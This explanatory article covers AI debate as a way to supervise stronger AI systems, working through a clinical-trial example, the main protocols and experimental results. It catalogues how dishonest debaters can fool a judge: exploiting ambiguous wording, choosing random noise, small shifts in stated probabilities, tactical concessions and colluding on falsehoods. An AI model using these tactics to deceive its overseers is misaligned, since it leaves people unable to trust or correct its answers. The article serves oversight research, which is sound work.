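# Settling factual disputes in AI debate when the judge cannot repeat the experiment

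## Why a judge may be unable to check a factual claim

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one argued better, and developers train both systems on the decision. The theory behind it comes from the study of computation, where a checker can in principle repeat any single step. Claims about the physical world are harder to check because they depend on observations that the judge was not there to make.

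Suppose a hospital group gives an AI research agent the files of a clinical trial in which 200 patients took a new drug and 200 took a placebo. The agent reports that the drug halves relapse, since 40 patients relapsed on the placebo and 20 on the drug. A second AI system with access to the same files disputes this. It argues that twelve more patients in the drug group stopped taking the drug, missed their follow-up visits and then relapsed, and that the agent counted them as healthy. With those twelve included, the drug group has 32 relapses, and the drug reduces relapse by a fifth. The judge has an afternoon to decide and cannot repeat the trial, which took three years.

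Reading the agent's work closely may not help much either. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the running example of an AI agent that does quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options, and unwritten rules such as not computing hundreds of subgroup results and then reporting the most surprising one. They think that even an expert would find the full output very difficult to judge directly. People already face this problem. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, both Anthropic and OpenAI report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust.

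The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The simplest approach would be to let the judge grade the agent's report as it stands. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. By the same logic, an agent trained on the judge's impression of its trial reports learns to write impressive reports.

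### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a five-step game in which a second system, as strong as the first, acts as critic.

1. Both systems, the debaters, see a question, such as "Does the drug halve relapse?"
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
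4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Nobody assigns a debater to the false side, so if the agent's figure is right, the second system can give the same figure and compete on the explanation.

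The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything that bears on the drug. One raises the twelve dropouts, the other answers, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check. A debater that changes the subject loses because it has left the objection unanswered. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that could fail in some settings, for example where the judge already believes the falsehood and will not give it up.

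The verdict settles one question, but its main use is in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as a number V between −1 and 1. The debater that answered the question receives V, and its critic receives −V. By the paper's definition, the rules succeed if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game (roughly, every stable pair of strategies). An agent that miscounts dropouts then loses reward whenever the critic can point to them, so it does better by counting them correctly from the start.

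Judges' time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdict and letting it decide most debates. After training, a user could simply take the answer from step 2. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes still running the debate at that stage, without a human, and trusting the answer unless the critic exposes a flaw.

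Rewarding a debater for persuading the judge can also teach it to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment in which a weaker AI judge supervised a stronger system, reported benefits from debate but forecast that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. The closest example may be the training of mathematical systems that Li and colleagues mention, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

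Two related methods also rest on answers to smaller questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system is then trained to produce the combined answer unaided, and the cycle repeats with the stronger system. The 2018 experiments used five toy computing problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person, so they don't show whether people can split up real questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which the AI system from one round helps a person grade the system in the next. In an example close to the drug case, one agent runs experiments and writes a paper, and another reviews whether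 the experiments were sound and the paper reflects the results. Whether small grading errors grow from round to round is an open question in that paper. In both methods, as in debate, the smaller questions about the drug end with what happened to 400 patients, and a system that lacks that information cannot produce it by splitting the question further.

### Four kinds of factual claim

How far the judge can get depends on which claim the debaters dispute.

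Some claims follow from premises that both debaters accept. If both accept that there were 40 relapses on the placebo and 20 on the drug, in groups of equal size, the judge can work out that the relapse rate was half as high on the drug. Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to treat any claim that both debaters accept as true, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. They admit that this assumption may be false, but argue that honesty is still the best strategy if it wins whenever one debater is honest. This argument covers deliberate lies better than shared mistakes, because two systems that misread the same file in the same way will agree on a wrong count.

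Other claims concern a record that the judge can open. These include whether patient 117's file shows a relapse in May, and most of the dispute about the dropouts. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of material that is too large for the judge to read, provided that the revealed part cannot be a lie. They give the example of a coin flip, where debaters cannot usefully argue over heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. A trial file meets the condition only if it is genuine, and even a genuine file will not show a relapse that no clinic entered.

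Frequency claims are harder to check. Doctors who say that a drug halves relapse mean patients of this sort in general, and the 400 in the trial are only a sample, so no single record can settle the claim. If the true relapse rate on the drug is 10%, a second group of 200 patients could easily show 15 relapses, or 26, by luck. Arguments about mechanisms are of limited help. Barnes and colleagues dropped a question about slinky springs from their experiments because videos clearly showed what happens, but none of their debaters could explain it convincingly. They do not expect debate to work when a debater can offer only the observation. Much medical evidence is like this, since a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why.

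The last kind of claim is about a single event, for example that a particular patient will relapse within the year. Waiting a year will show whether she relapses, but not whether 0.1 was the right probability to give beforehand, because either outcome is compatible with 0.1. An observer can only collect many forecasts from the same source and check whether about a tenth of the events forecast at 0.1 occur, which turns the question into one about a frequency.

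### Re-runs and replications

A judge who wants more than argument can ask for a re-run, which repeats the analysis, or a replication, which repeats the study. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Re-running the agent's code takes minutes, but if the code miscounts dropouts, it will return the same 20 relapses. A replication needs new patients, and a failed one is harder to interpret because a different result can come from error, fraud or a real source of variation that nobody had noticed.

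AI agents have made re-runs much easier, though many are still impossible. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that re-analysed 20 published studies of a large US cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, counting a numerical claim as reproduced if the result was within 5% of the published figure. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, 212 failed because the data were unavailable and only 48 because of the agent's own errors. Machine-learning papers were harder to reproduce in *RECLAIM*, where the best agent tested reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, and 12% of those without code. Stronger models may well do better, but they will not recover a lost data set. AI research systems also often fail to release what is needed to re-run their own work.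 *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution logs that a re-run needs.

Even when a re-run reproduces the numbers, people can still dispute how to interpret them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an AI reviewer recomputed the results in the first drafts of five AI-written studies and found mainly problems of interpretation. Liu and colleagues also tried a check between a re-run and a replication, in which they kept the data and changed one defensible choice in the analysis at a time. This flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings as possibly fragile. Experts looked at ten of the 55 and judged that nine did not show a consequential change, which suggests that the flags are more useful for deciding what to examine than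 for settling a dispute.

### Oracle, completeness and soundness

In the theory of debate, the oracle is whatever answers a final question. For Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, this is human judgement together with outside feedback such as search results or a sensor reading. The debaters use knowledge from training to predict what the oracle would answer. The judge actually asks it, and each question takes human effort, so a good protocol needs few questions. In the drug case, opening patient 117's file is a question to the oracle.

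A debate protocol works if it is both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest debater defending a true claim wins with at least some probability c above one half, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a false claim wins against an honest opponent with at most some probability s below one half, whatever its defender does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. If an honest defender of a true claim has a two-in-three chance of winning each debate, they win the majority of three independent debates about 74% of the time.

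Both properties are defined by the oracle's answers, so if a clinic recorded a relapse as a missed appointment, a sound protocol can still reward the wrong side. An oracle also can't report the results of treating another 400 patients until somebody treats them. Moreover, the guarantees cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol may secure a correct verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys, so a judge could rule correctly on the dropouts and come away with a false idea of the drug's safety.

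### Prices and scores for a stated probability

Many arguments about evidence consist of several points that are weak alone but strong together. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. Debaters then need a reason to state their confidence truthfully, and a bet can give them one.

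A bet can show how likely someone thinks a claim is. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a second trial also finds fewer relapses on the drug than on the placebo, and nothing otherwise. At a price of 70 cents, someone who puts the chance at 0.8 expects to gain ten cents on average by buying the ticket, and someone who puts it at 0.6 expects to gain the same amount by selling it. Someone who expects no profit from either trade believes the chance is 0.7.

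A scoring rule gets the same information without a trading partner. The speaker states a probability p and later receives a payment that depends on p and on the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The rule is proper if the speaker's average payment is highest when p is what they really believe. One such rule pays 1 − (p − outcome)². For someone who believes 0.7, the two possible reports compare as follows:

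- Saying 0.7 pays 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false, so the expected payment is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.
- Saying 1 pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the expected payment is 0.70.

A speaker who believes q and says p expects a score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on what they say, and it is zero when p equals q. The square is needed because a rule that scored 1 minus the plain distance between p and the outcome would reward exaggeration: a speaker who believes 0.7 would expect 0.58 for saying 0.7 and 0.70 for saying 1.

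A rule that scores debaters on the probabilities they state needs an outcome to score them against. A second trial would supply one, but only years later. If nobody runs it, the obvious substitute is the judge's verdict. A debater scored that way scores best by stating the probability that the judge will accept the claim, which may be far from the probability that the claim is true.

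## Narrowing a dispute to one point the judge can check

A judge's verdict is more likely to be correct when the judge has only a small question to decide. Debaters can narrow a large question, such as whether a drug halves relapse, to a small one, such as whether patient 117's file shows a relapse in May. This works because if a debater supports a false claim with subclaims that would together prove it, at least one of those subclaims is false. The opponent picks the subclaim to attack, the debater defends it with smaller subclaims, and they repeat this step (computer scientists call it recursion) until they disagree about something the judge can check.

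The simplest rule for combining subclaims is that the main claim is true if all its subclaims are true. Li and colleagues describe this as a classic debate strategy. If each claim rests on three subclaims and the debaters go down five levels, the argument ends in 243 small claims, and the judge rules on one of them.

The judge can ignore the other 242 only if the opponent attacks the right subclaim at every level. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, but an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can guess that the winner is probably the stronger player. A single game between beginners would be much weaker evidence about the first move.

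The judge should not stop the debate as soon as they feel sure. In an example from the same paper, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped partway would have missed the next fact. The debate ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

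### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a question that a judge could answer without help. A dishonest debater claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20. An honest debater correctly says there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

1. The dishonest debater splits its claim. It says that there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20.
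2. There really are four primes from 11 to 20, so the honest debater accepts that part. It objects to the other part and says that there are four primes up to 10.
3. The dishonest debater has to defend five primes up to 10. It says that two of them lie between 5 and 10, which leaves three up to 5.
4. Three is the right number up to 5, so the honest debater objects that only one prime lies between 5 and 10.
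5. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 by hand. Only 7 is prime, so the honest debater wins this round and with it the whole debate.

The true counts add up to eight, so the dishonest debater had to put the extra prime somewhere in the range, though it could have chosen a different place. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds. The judge does one addition per round and tests one number at the end.

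The same procedure works on the trial. The agent says 20 of the 200 patients in the drug group relapsed. It gives separate counts for patients 1 to 100 and 101 to 200, and the critic says which count is wrong. After eight halvings they are arguing about one patient, and the judge opens that patient's file. If the file shows a relapse the agent missed, the figure of 20 is wrong. The critic's figure of 32 could still be wrong too, so to defend it the critic has to give its own counts and let the agent look for a patient the critic has misclassified.

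Irving and colleagues point out that debating even a simple average over a large data set takes several rounds, and that the debaters need to describe each subset in a way the judge understands. This is easy if the patients are numbered. They are less sure about arguments that weigh different kinds of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by something like addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. For example, a doctor weighing a trial result against a known side effect has to do more than add up counts.

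Debaters can also narrow a dispute about a long calculation, such as the agent's statistical analysis. One debater states the result after half the steps and after all of them, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. The judge then checks that step without re-running the analysis. This method fails for processes with random noise at every step, because a debater can choose noise that looks plausible at each step but adds up to a very unlikely result.

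Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge needs to read. In their version, one debater writes out every step of the calculation and the other points to a single step it says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits (yes-or-no digits), 20 to find the step and three for its two inputs and its output. They also prove that if a yes-or-no answer depends on all the bits in the data, the judge must read at least the base-2 logarithm of their number, which rounds up to eight for 200 patients' outcomes. The method saves work only for the judge, since the first debater's transcript is as long as the calculation.

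These results assume that the judge can look up any piece of the original data. If the judge can't, the debate may end in a claim that nobody can check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes one set of judge instructions for mathematical questions where the judge has no search tool. Under these instructions, an answer counts as wrong if it relies on an advanced published result without proving it, because the debater may have invented the result. A debater in mathematics can respond by supplying the proof, but a debater who says that patient 117 relapsed has nothing comparable to offer except the clinic's file.

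### Committing to a claim in advance

Narrowing works only if the debaters cannot change their claims during the argument. A debater who claims there are nine primes, loses a point and then claims there are seven could prolong the dispute forever. Precommitment prevents this by requiring each debater to state its claim before the argument starts and keep to it.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a dispute over a mathematical proof several thousand pages long. One debater says that the first mistake is on page 1729, and the other replies that the disputed step follows from an earlier theorem. The first debater cannot now reject that theorem, because by naming the first mistake it accepted everything before it. The judge then only has to decide whether one step follows from the others, perhaps without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues are not sure that people can do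 this reliably.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested precommitment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw an image and the judge did not. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all, and could not misreport them. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

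With precommitment, the liar named a false digit before the first move, and the judge compared only the two named digits. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits and the liar won if the judge chose a wrong one, so the liar could hint at a 3 and later switch to an 8.

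| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's win rate with precommitment | Honest side's win rate without precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The honest side did better than random pixels with or without precommitment, but with four pixels most of the gain came from precommitment. Precommitment also made the order of play matter less. With six pixels and no precommitment, the honest side won 81.5% of games when the liar moved first and 67.4% when the honest side did. With precommitment, it won 90.4% and 87.4%, respectively.

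Most lies that still succeeded involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To show that a digit is not an 8, an honest debater needs to reveal a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink. The drug trial would have the same problem if debaters could show the judge only files that record a relapse, since the agent could not use an empty file to refute a relapse the critic made up.

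The experiment is a very simplified version of debate. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose the pixels by trying 10,000 continuations per move against the judge itself, which approximates very strong play. The players could mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to show. The result is therefore some evidence about disputes over genuine records, but little evidence about debaters who make false statements in words.

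A second game did use words. Two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog, argued about which it was, and could each reveal one pixel to a judge who had not seen it. In the researchers' informal games, the honest player usually won. One pixel was enough because a player could state the colour of any other pixel. An opponent who knew the statement was false could reveal that pixel and win, so leaving it hidden amounted to admitting that the statement was true. In the same way, a judge with time to open one patient file can accept many statements about other files, as long as each debater has read them all and could have asked for any one to be opened.

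### Ambiguity and cross-examination

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people, mostly on physics puzzles that confuse non-experts. The dishonest debater often avoided committing to anything by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable. The researchers then made the debaters narrow the dispute to a single claim, and found that dishonest debaters could exploit unclear wording.

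One of their puzzles was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that made that step true. This was difficult to explain to the judge in 250 characters.

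The dishonest debater could have used the same trick in the prime debate. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two such primes, 5 and 7. But the debater has then counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the primes up to 5.

The phrase "on the drug" causes similar trouble in the trial. The agent might argue that 20 patients on the drug relapsed, that 200 patients were on the drug, and that the relapse rate was therefore 10%. The first statement is true only if the phrase means patients who kept taking the drug, and the second only if it also covers those who stopped.

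Barnes and colleagues' solution is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent taken from the moment the opponent wrote the claim. The copy does not know which step will be attacked and cannot communicate with other copies. The debater may ask the question several times and show the judge one of the answers. In the prime debate, the honest debater asked what "between 5 and 10" meant. The copy answered that it meant greater than 5 and at most 10, which made the count of two false.

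In the iceberg case, the honest debater asks copies of its opponent whether the displacement includes the air. If the copies usually say that it does not, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If they usually say that it does, it attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. An opponent that refuses to answer is harder to deal with, though the judge can see the refusal. In the drug case, the critic would ask whether "on the drug" includes patients who stopped taking it. Cross-examination establishes what a debater means by a phrase, but not what a nurse meant by writing "lost to follow-up" in a file.

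Unlike people, AI systems are easy to copy. For debates between people, one proposed substitute for copying was to give each debater a partner who leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. This substitute had not been tested. The paper reports that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, which is fairly weak evidence. It also reports a suspicion that the game has no stable pair of strategies, because a debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent and still agree with its own copies, and the two debaters are copies of each other. This could make training unstable.

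### What unlimited debaters could settle

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need, models the judge as a program whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. A single adviser can help such a judge with any problem whose solution is easy to check once found. Irving and colleagues proved that with two opposing debaters making a moderate number of statements, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

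Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, so even checking one would take exponential time. When a calculation's intermediate results are too large for the judge to read, a liar can describe the halfway result vaguely and later interpret the description to fit whichever half the opponent attacks. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the liar for single digits of the halfway result. If the copies agree, the liar has in effect committed to one result, and one of the halves must contain an error. If they disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

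Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error in a false argument. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as only analogies and do not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE.

### The rules of 2019–20

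Barnes and colleagues combined recursion and cross-examination in one set of rules.

1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's claims, or to the way the claims fit together, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to its argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
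4. The debaters start a new round about one of the challenged objections. One defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. They stop at a fixed depth, or earlier if no challenged objection is left. The judge decides whether the claim in the last round is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

A debater may cross-examine at any point instead of making an argument. Both debaters write at the same time and must each build their own case, because a dishonest debater who set the terms of the discussion could often lead the judge to a wrong answer using only true claims. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and had concluded that free-form debates would not achieve this.

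The rule on concessions is a weak point. If a debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge is supposed to assume that each objection was probably valid. The authors are fairly sure that this is wrong, because debaters concede for tactical reasons. If the honest debater would win 90% of the time after conceding a false objection and 85% of the time after challenging it, it does better to concede, and the judge then takes something false as settled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the AI debaters may not concede, and each has to defend one of two opposing statements until the end. This prevents tactical concessions, but the judge learns nothing from continued disagreement, since a debater who knows that its statement is false has to keep defending it.

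### When both debaters are wrong

Under the 2019–20 rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, and the judge doesn't have to weigh the two cases as a whole. If neither debater is perfectly honest, narrowing can lead to the wrong verdict even when the judge makes no mistake.

Suppose that 28 patients in the drug group relapsed. The agent says 20 because it missed eight relapses among the dropouts. The critic says 32 because it counted those eight but also misread four files that describe a different illness. If the debaters narrow the dispute to one of the eight missed relapses, the judge opens the file, correctly rules against the agent and rewards the critic's 32. If they narrow it to one of the four misread files, the judge correctly rules against the critic and rewards the agent's 20. The verdict depends on which objection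 they pursue. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing one and provisionally let the dishonest debater choose, which doesn't help when both figures are wrong. Assuming that one side is honest makes the error worse, because a judge who catches the agent in a mistake then has reason to accept everything the critic said, including its reading of the four files.

Barnes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that honesty is still the best strategy, but they say little about the long period of training before both debaters become honest. They worry that the judge may reward only complete honesty, and not becoming less dishonest, which would make honesty hard to learn. One reader replied that if both debaters lie, the one who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first, so there should be some pressure towards honesty. The reader said this depends on how much judges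 reward a debater for being right about irrelevant details.

One way around the problem is to have the debate decide only whether a particular answer is correct, so that one side is always right. Under the judge instructions quoted earlier from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice wins if her original answer is correct, and Bob wins if it is not. In the trial, the judge would rule that 20 is wrong without endorsing 32, and would need further debates to find out that 28 is right.

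Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped the requirement that one side wins and the other loses. One AI system proposes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. If the critic agrees, both win when the answer is right and both lose when it is wrong. They tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The critic helped in three pairs, mainly because judges accepted wrong answers less often (by 7 to 10 percentage points), and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the objections instead of only summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

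The researchers did not train any systems this way, and training could bring out a problem that Irving and colleagues warned about in 2018. If both debaters can win together, they may learn to agree on falsehoods that sound consistent, with nobody to point out the error to the judge. Irving and colleagues kept the game zero-sum for this reason.

Sometimes neither debater should give an exact figure. If the four disputed files are missing, the most either can honestly say is that between 28 and 32 patients relapsed. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission against an opponent who argues that the question has an answer. They add that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. A debater that gives a confident figure when it should have admitted ignorance would be harder to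 notice if its opponent cannot convince the judge that the figure is unjustified.

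## Testing a stated probability by sampling

Narrowing a long calculation to one disputed step fails when a dishonest agent can choose the random outcome at each step. Suppose the agent simulates a second trial, in which each of 200 patients on the drug has a 10% chance of relapse, and reports that nobody relapsed. Whichever patient the critic picks, the judge will find that the agent reported the most likely outcome. But the chance that none of the 200 relapse is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion.

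Irving and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and left it open. One option is to fix all the random numbers in advance as part of the question, so the liar cannot choose them. They doubted real systems could learn to play that version, especially where a small early change has large effects later. The critic could also name a quantity with an implausible value, such as a total of zero relapses where about 20 would be normal, but they did not believe such a quantity always exists. Or the critic could show its own simulation that looks just as plausible and supports the opposite conclusion. A dishonest critic can do the same to a fair simulation, for example by answering its 19 relapses with a rare run that produced 30.

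Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state a confidence for each point and be open to attack only for overconfidence. This matters most when a case combines several weak pieces of evidence. If a case rests on five independent points that are each 70% likely to be right, there is an 83% chance that at least one is wrong. Under this rule, an opponent can't defeat a point offered at 0.7 by objecting that it might be wrong, but can defeat it by showing that 0.4 would have been right. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before relying on the rule, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. The judge also needs a way to tell whether 0.7 was too high, and learning whether the point was true will not settle that.

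### A probability for every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2023 that deals with both problems under certain assumptions. They call it doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. It applies to a process M, either a computer program or a set of plain-language instructions, that runs for T steps and outputs yes or no. Some steps put a question to the oracle, whose answer may vary when a step repeats the question. Debater A claims that M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this.

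1. A states the probability that the current step gives a yes, in light of the earlier steps.
2. A copy of each debater names a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The rules add the two and drop the whole-number part, so 0.83 and 0.42 give 0.25.
3. If the result is no larger than A's stated probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. B either lets the step stand, in which case the debate moves on, or stops the debate.
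5. If B stops, the verifier (the judge, applying the rules) puts the disputed question to the oracle many times. B wins if the share of yes answers differs from A's probability by more than a small margin, and A wins if it does not.
6. If B never stops, the result of the last step decides, and A wins if it is a yes.

The joint number prevents a lying agent from choosing the noise. As long as one of the two copies picks its number at random and neither sees the other's, the sum is random. In the simulated trial, an agent that states a 10% chance of relapse for each patient will get roughly 20 relapses. To get none, it has to state much lower probabilities, and the critic can stop the debate at any of them.

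Suppose one step asks whether a randomly chosen clinician would read patient 117's file as showing a relapse. A says the probability is 0.1. B has read the notes, thinks 0.6 is closer, and stops the debate. The verifier shows the file to a large number of clinicians, and if 58% of them see a relapse, A loses. If only about a tenth do, B loses for stopping without good reason. Because stopping ends the debate, the verifier tests at most one step, however long the process is. A can lose for a figure that is too low as well as one that is too high, whereas the 2018 suggestion covered only figures that were too high.

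### When small errors add up

A liar has another option, which is to shift every stated probability by an amount too small for the verifier to notice. Over T steps, errors of around 1/T each can add up to a large change in the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the process. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle, and let M(x, O) be the final answer of the process on input x when it consults O. The process is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every x,

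|P(M(x, O) = yes) − P(M(x, O′) = yes)| < K × the maximum over all questions z of |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|.

The left side is how much the probability of a final yes changes when O′ replaces O. The maximum on the right is the largest difference between the two oracles on any single question. If K is 1 and every answer is off by at most 0.01, the final probability is off by less than 0.01.

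Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a group of people who each answer a yes-or-no question. Small errors in the answers barely change the average but can change the parity, which is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, because one wrong answer flips it. With 200 people whose answers are each wrong 1% of the time, the parity is correct only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. They think it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, because any real estimate of what people would answer contains small errors. Li and colleagues say the 2023 protocol solves a limited class of problems, and later protocols rely on a related condition, stability.

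By the theorem, the verifier for a K-Lipschitz process needs to ask the oracle O(K²) questions, a number that grows in proportion to K² and does not depend on T. If A's claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5. If the process outputs yes with probability below 1/3, a dishonest A wins against an honest B with probability at most 2/5. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The theorem gives no guarantee for claims in between, where the process outputs yes about half the time.

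The guarantees are modest because the process is noisy. A process that returns yes two-thirds of the time will return no in a third of honest debates. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority verdict raises the chance of a correct verdict from 3/5 to about 95%. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that a correct verdict does not rule out unwanted disclosure to the judge, which applies to this protocol too.

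The judge could instead run the process directly, which takes at most T questions to the oracle. The protocol therefore saves effort only if K² is well below T or, in the paper's terms, if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For a process with a million steps, the saving is gone once K reaches 1,000. Every process with T steps satisfies the condition for some K of about T, but a K that large saves nothing. For example, the parity of 200 answers has a K of about 200, so K² is 40,000, and asking all 200 people takes far less effort.

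A majority vote can fall on either side of this line, depending on how evenly opinion is divided. Suppose 200 people vote, and opinion is so close that a new poll would give a yes majority only two times in three. K is then about 11 and K² about 120, or around 60% of the number of voters, and that percentage stays about the same however many people vote. If four in five people would say yes, K stays below 4 for any number of voters, so the saving grows with the size of the vote.

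The previous section showed that a judge may need to read only 23 bits of a million-step calculation, but that result was for calculations without such an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem how human-judgement queries affect the number of bits the judge must read.

### How many samples the verifier needs

The O(K²) notation omits a constant factor, which is very large in the proof. The proof sets d to 150K, and the verifier draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples, or about 19.9 million when K is 1.

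| Quantity in the proof | Formula | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a stated probability that the proof allows for | 1/d | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| Gap at which an honest B stops the debate | 1/(2d) | 0.0033 | 0.00033 |
| Gap at which the verifier rules against A | 1/(4d) | 0.0017 | 0.00017 |
| Samples the verifier draws | 192 × d² × ln 100 | 19.9 million | 1.99 billion |

B waits for a wider gap than the verifier needs so that the verifier almost always agrees when an honest B stops the debate. The number 150 comes from the soundness guarantee. The process itself may accept a false claim with probability up to 1/3. Undetected errors add at most K/d, or 1/150, and the proof allows another 3/50 for sampling mistakes. These bounds add up to exactly 2/5.

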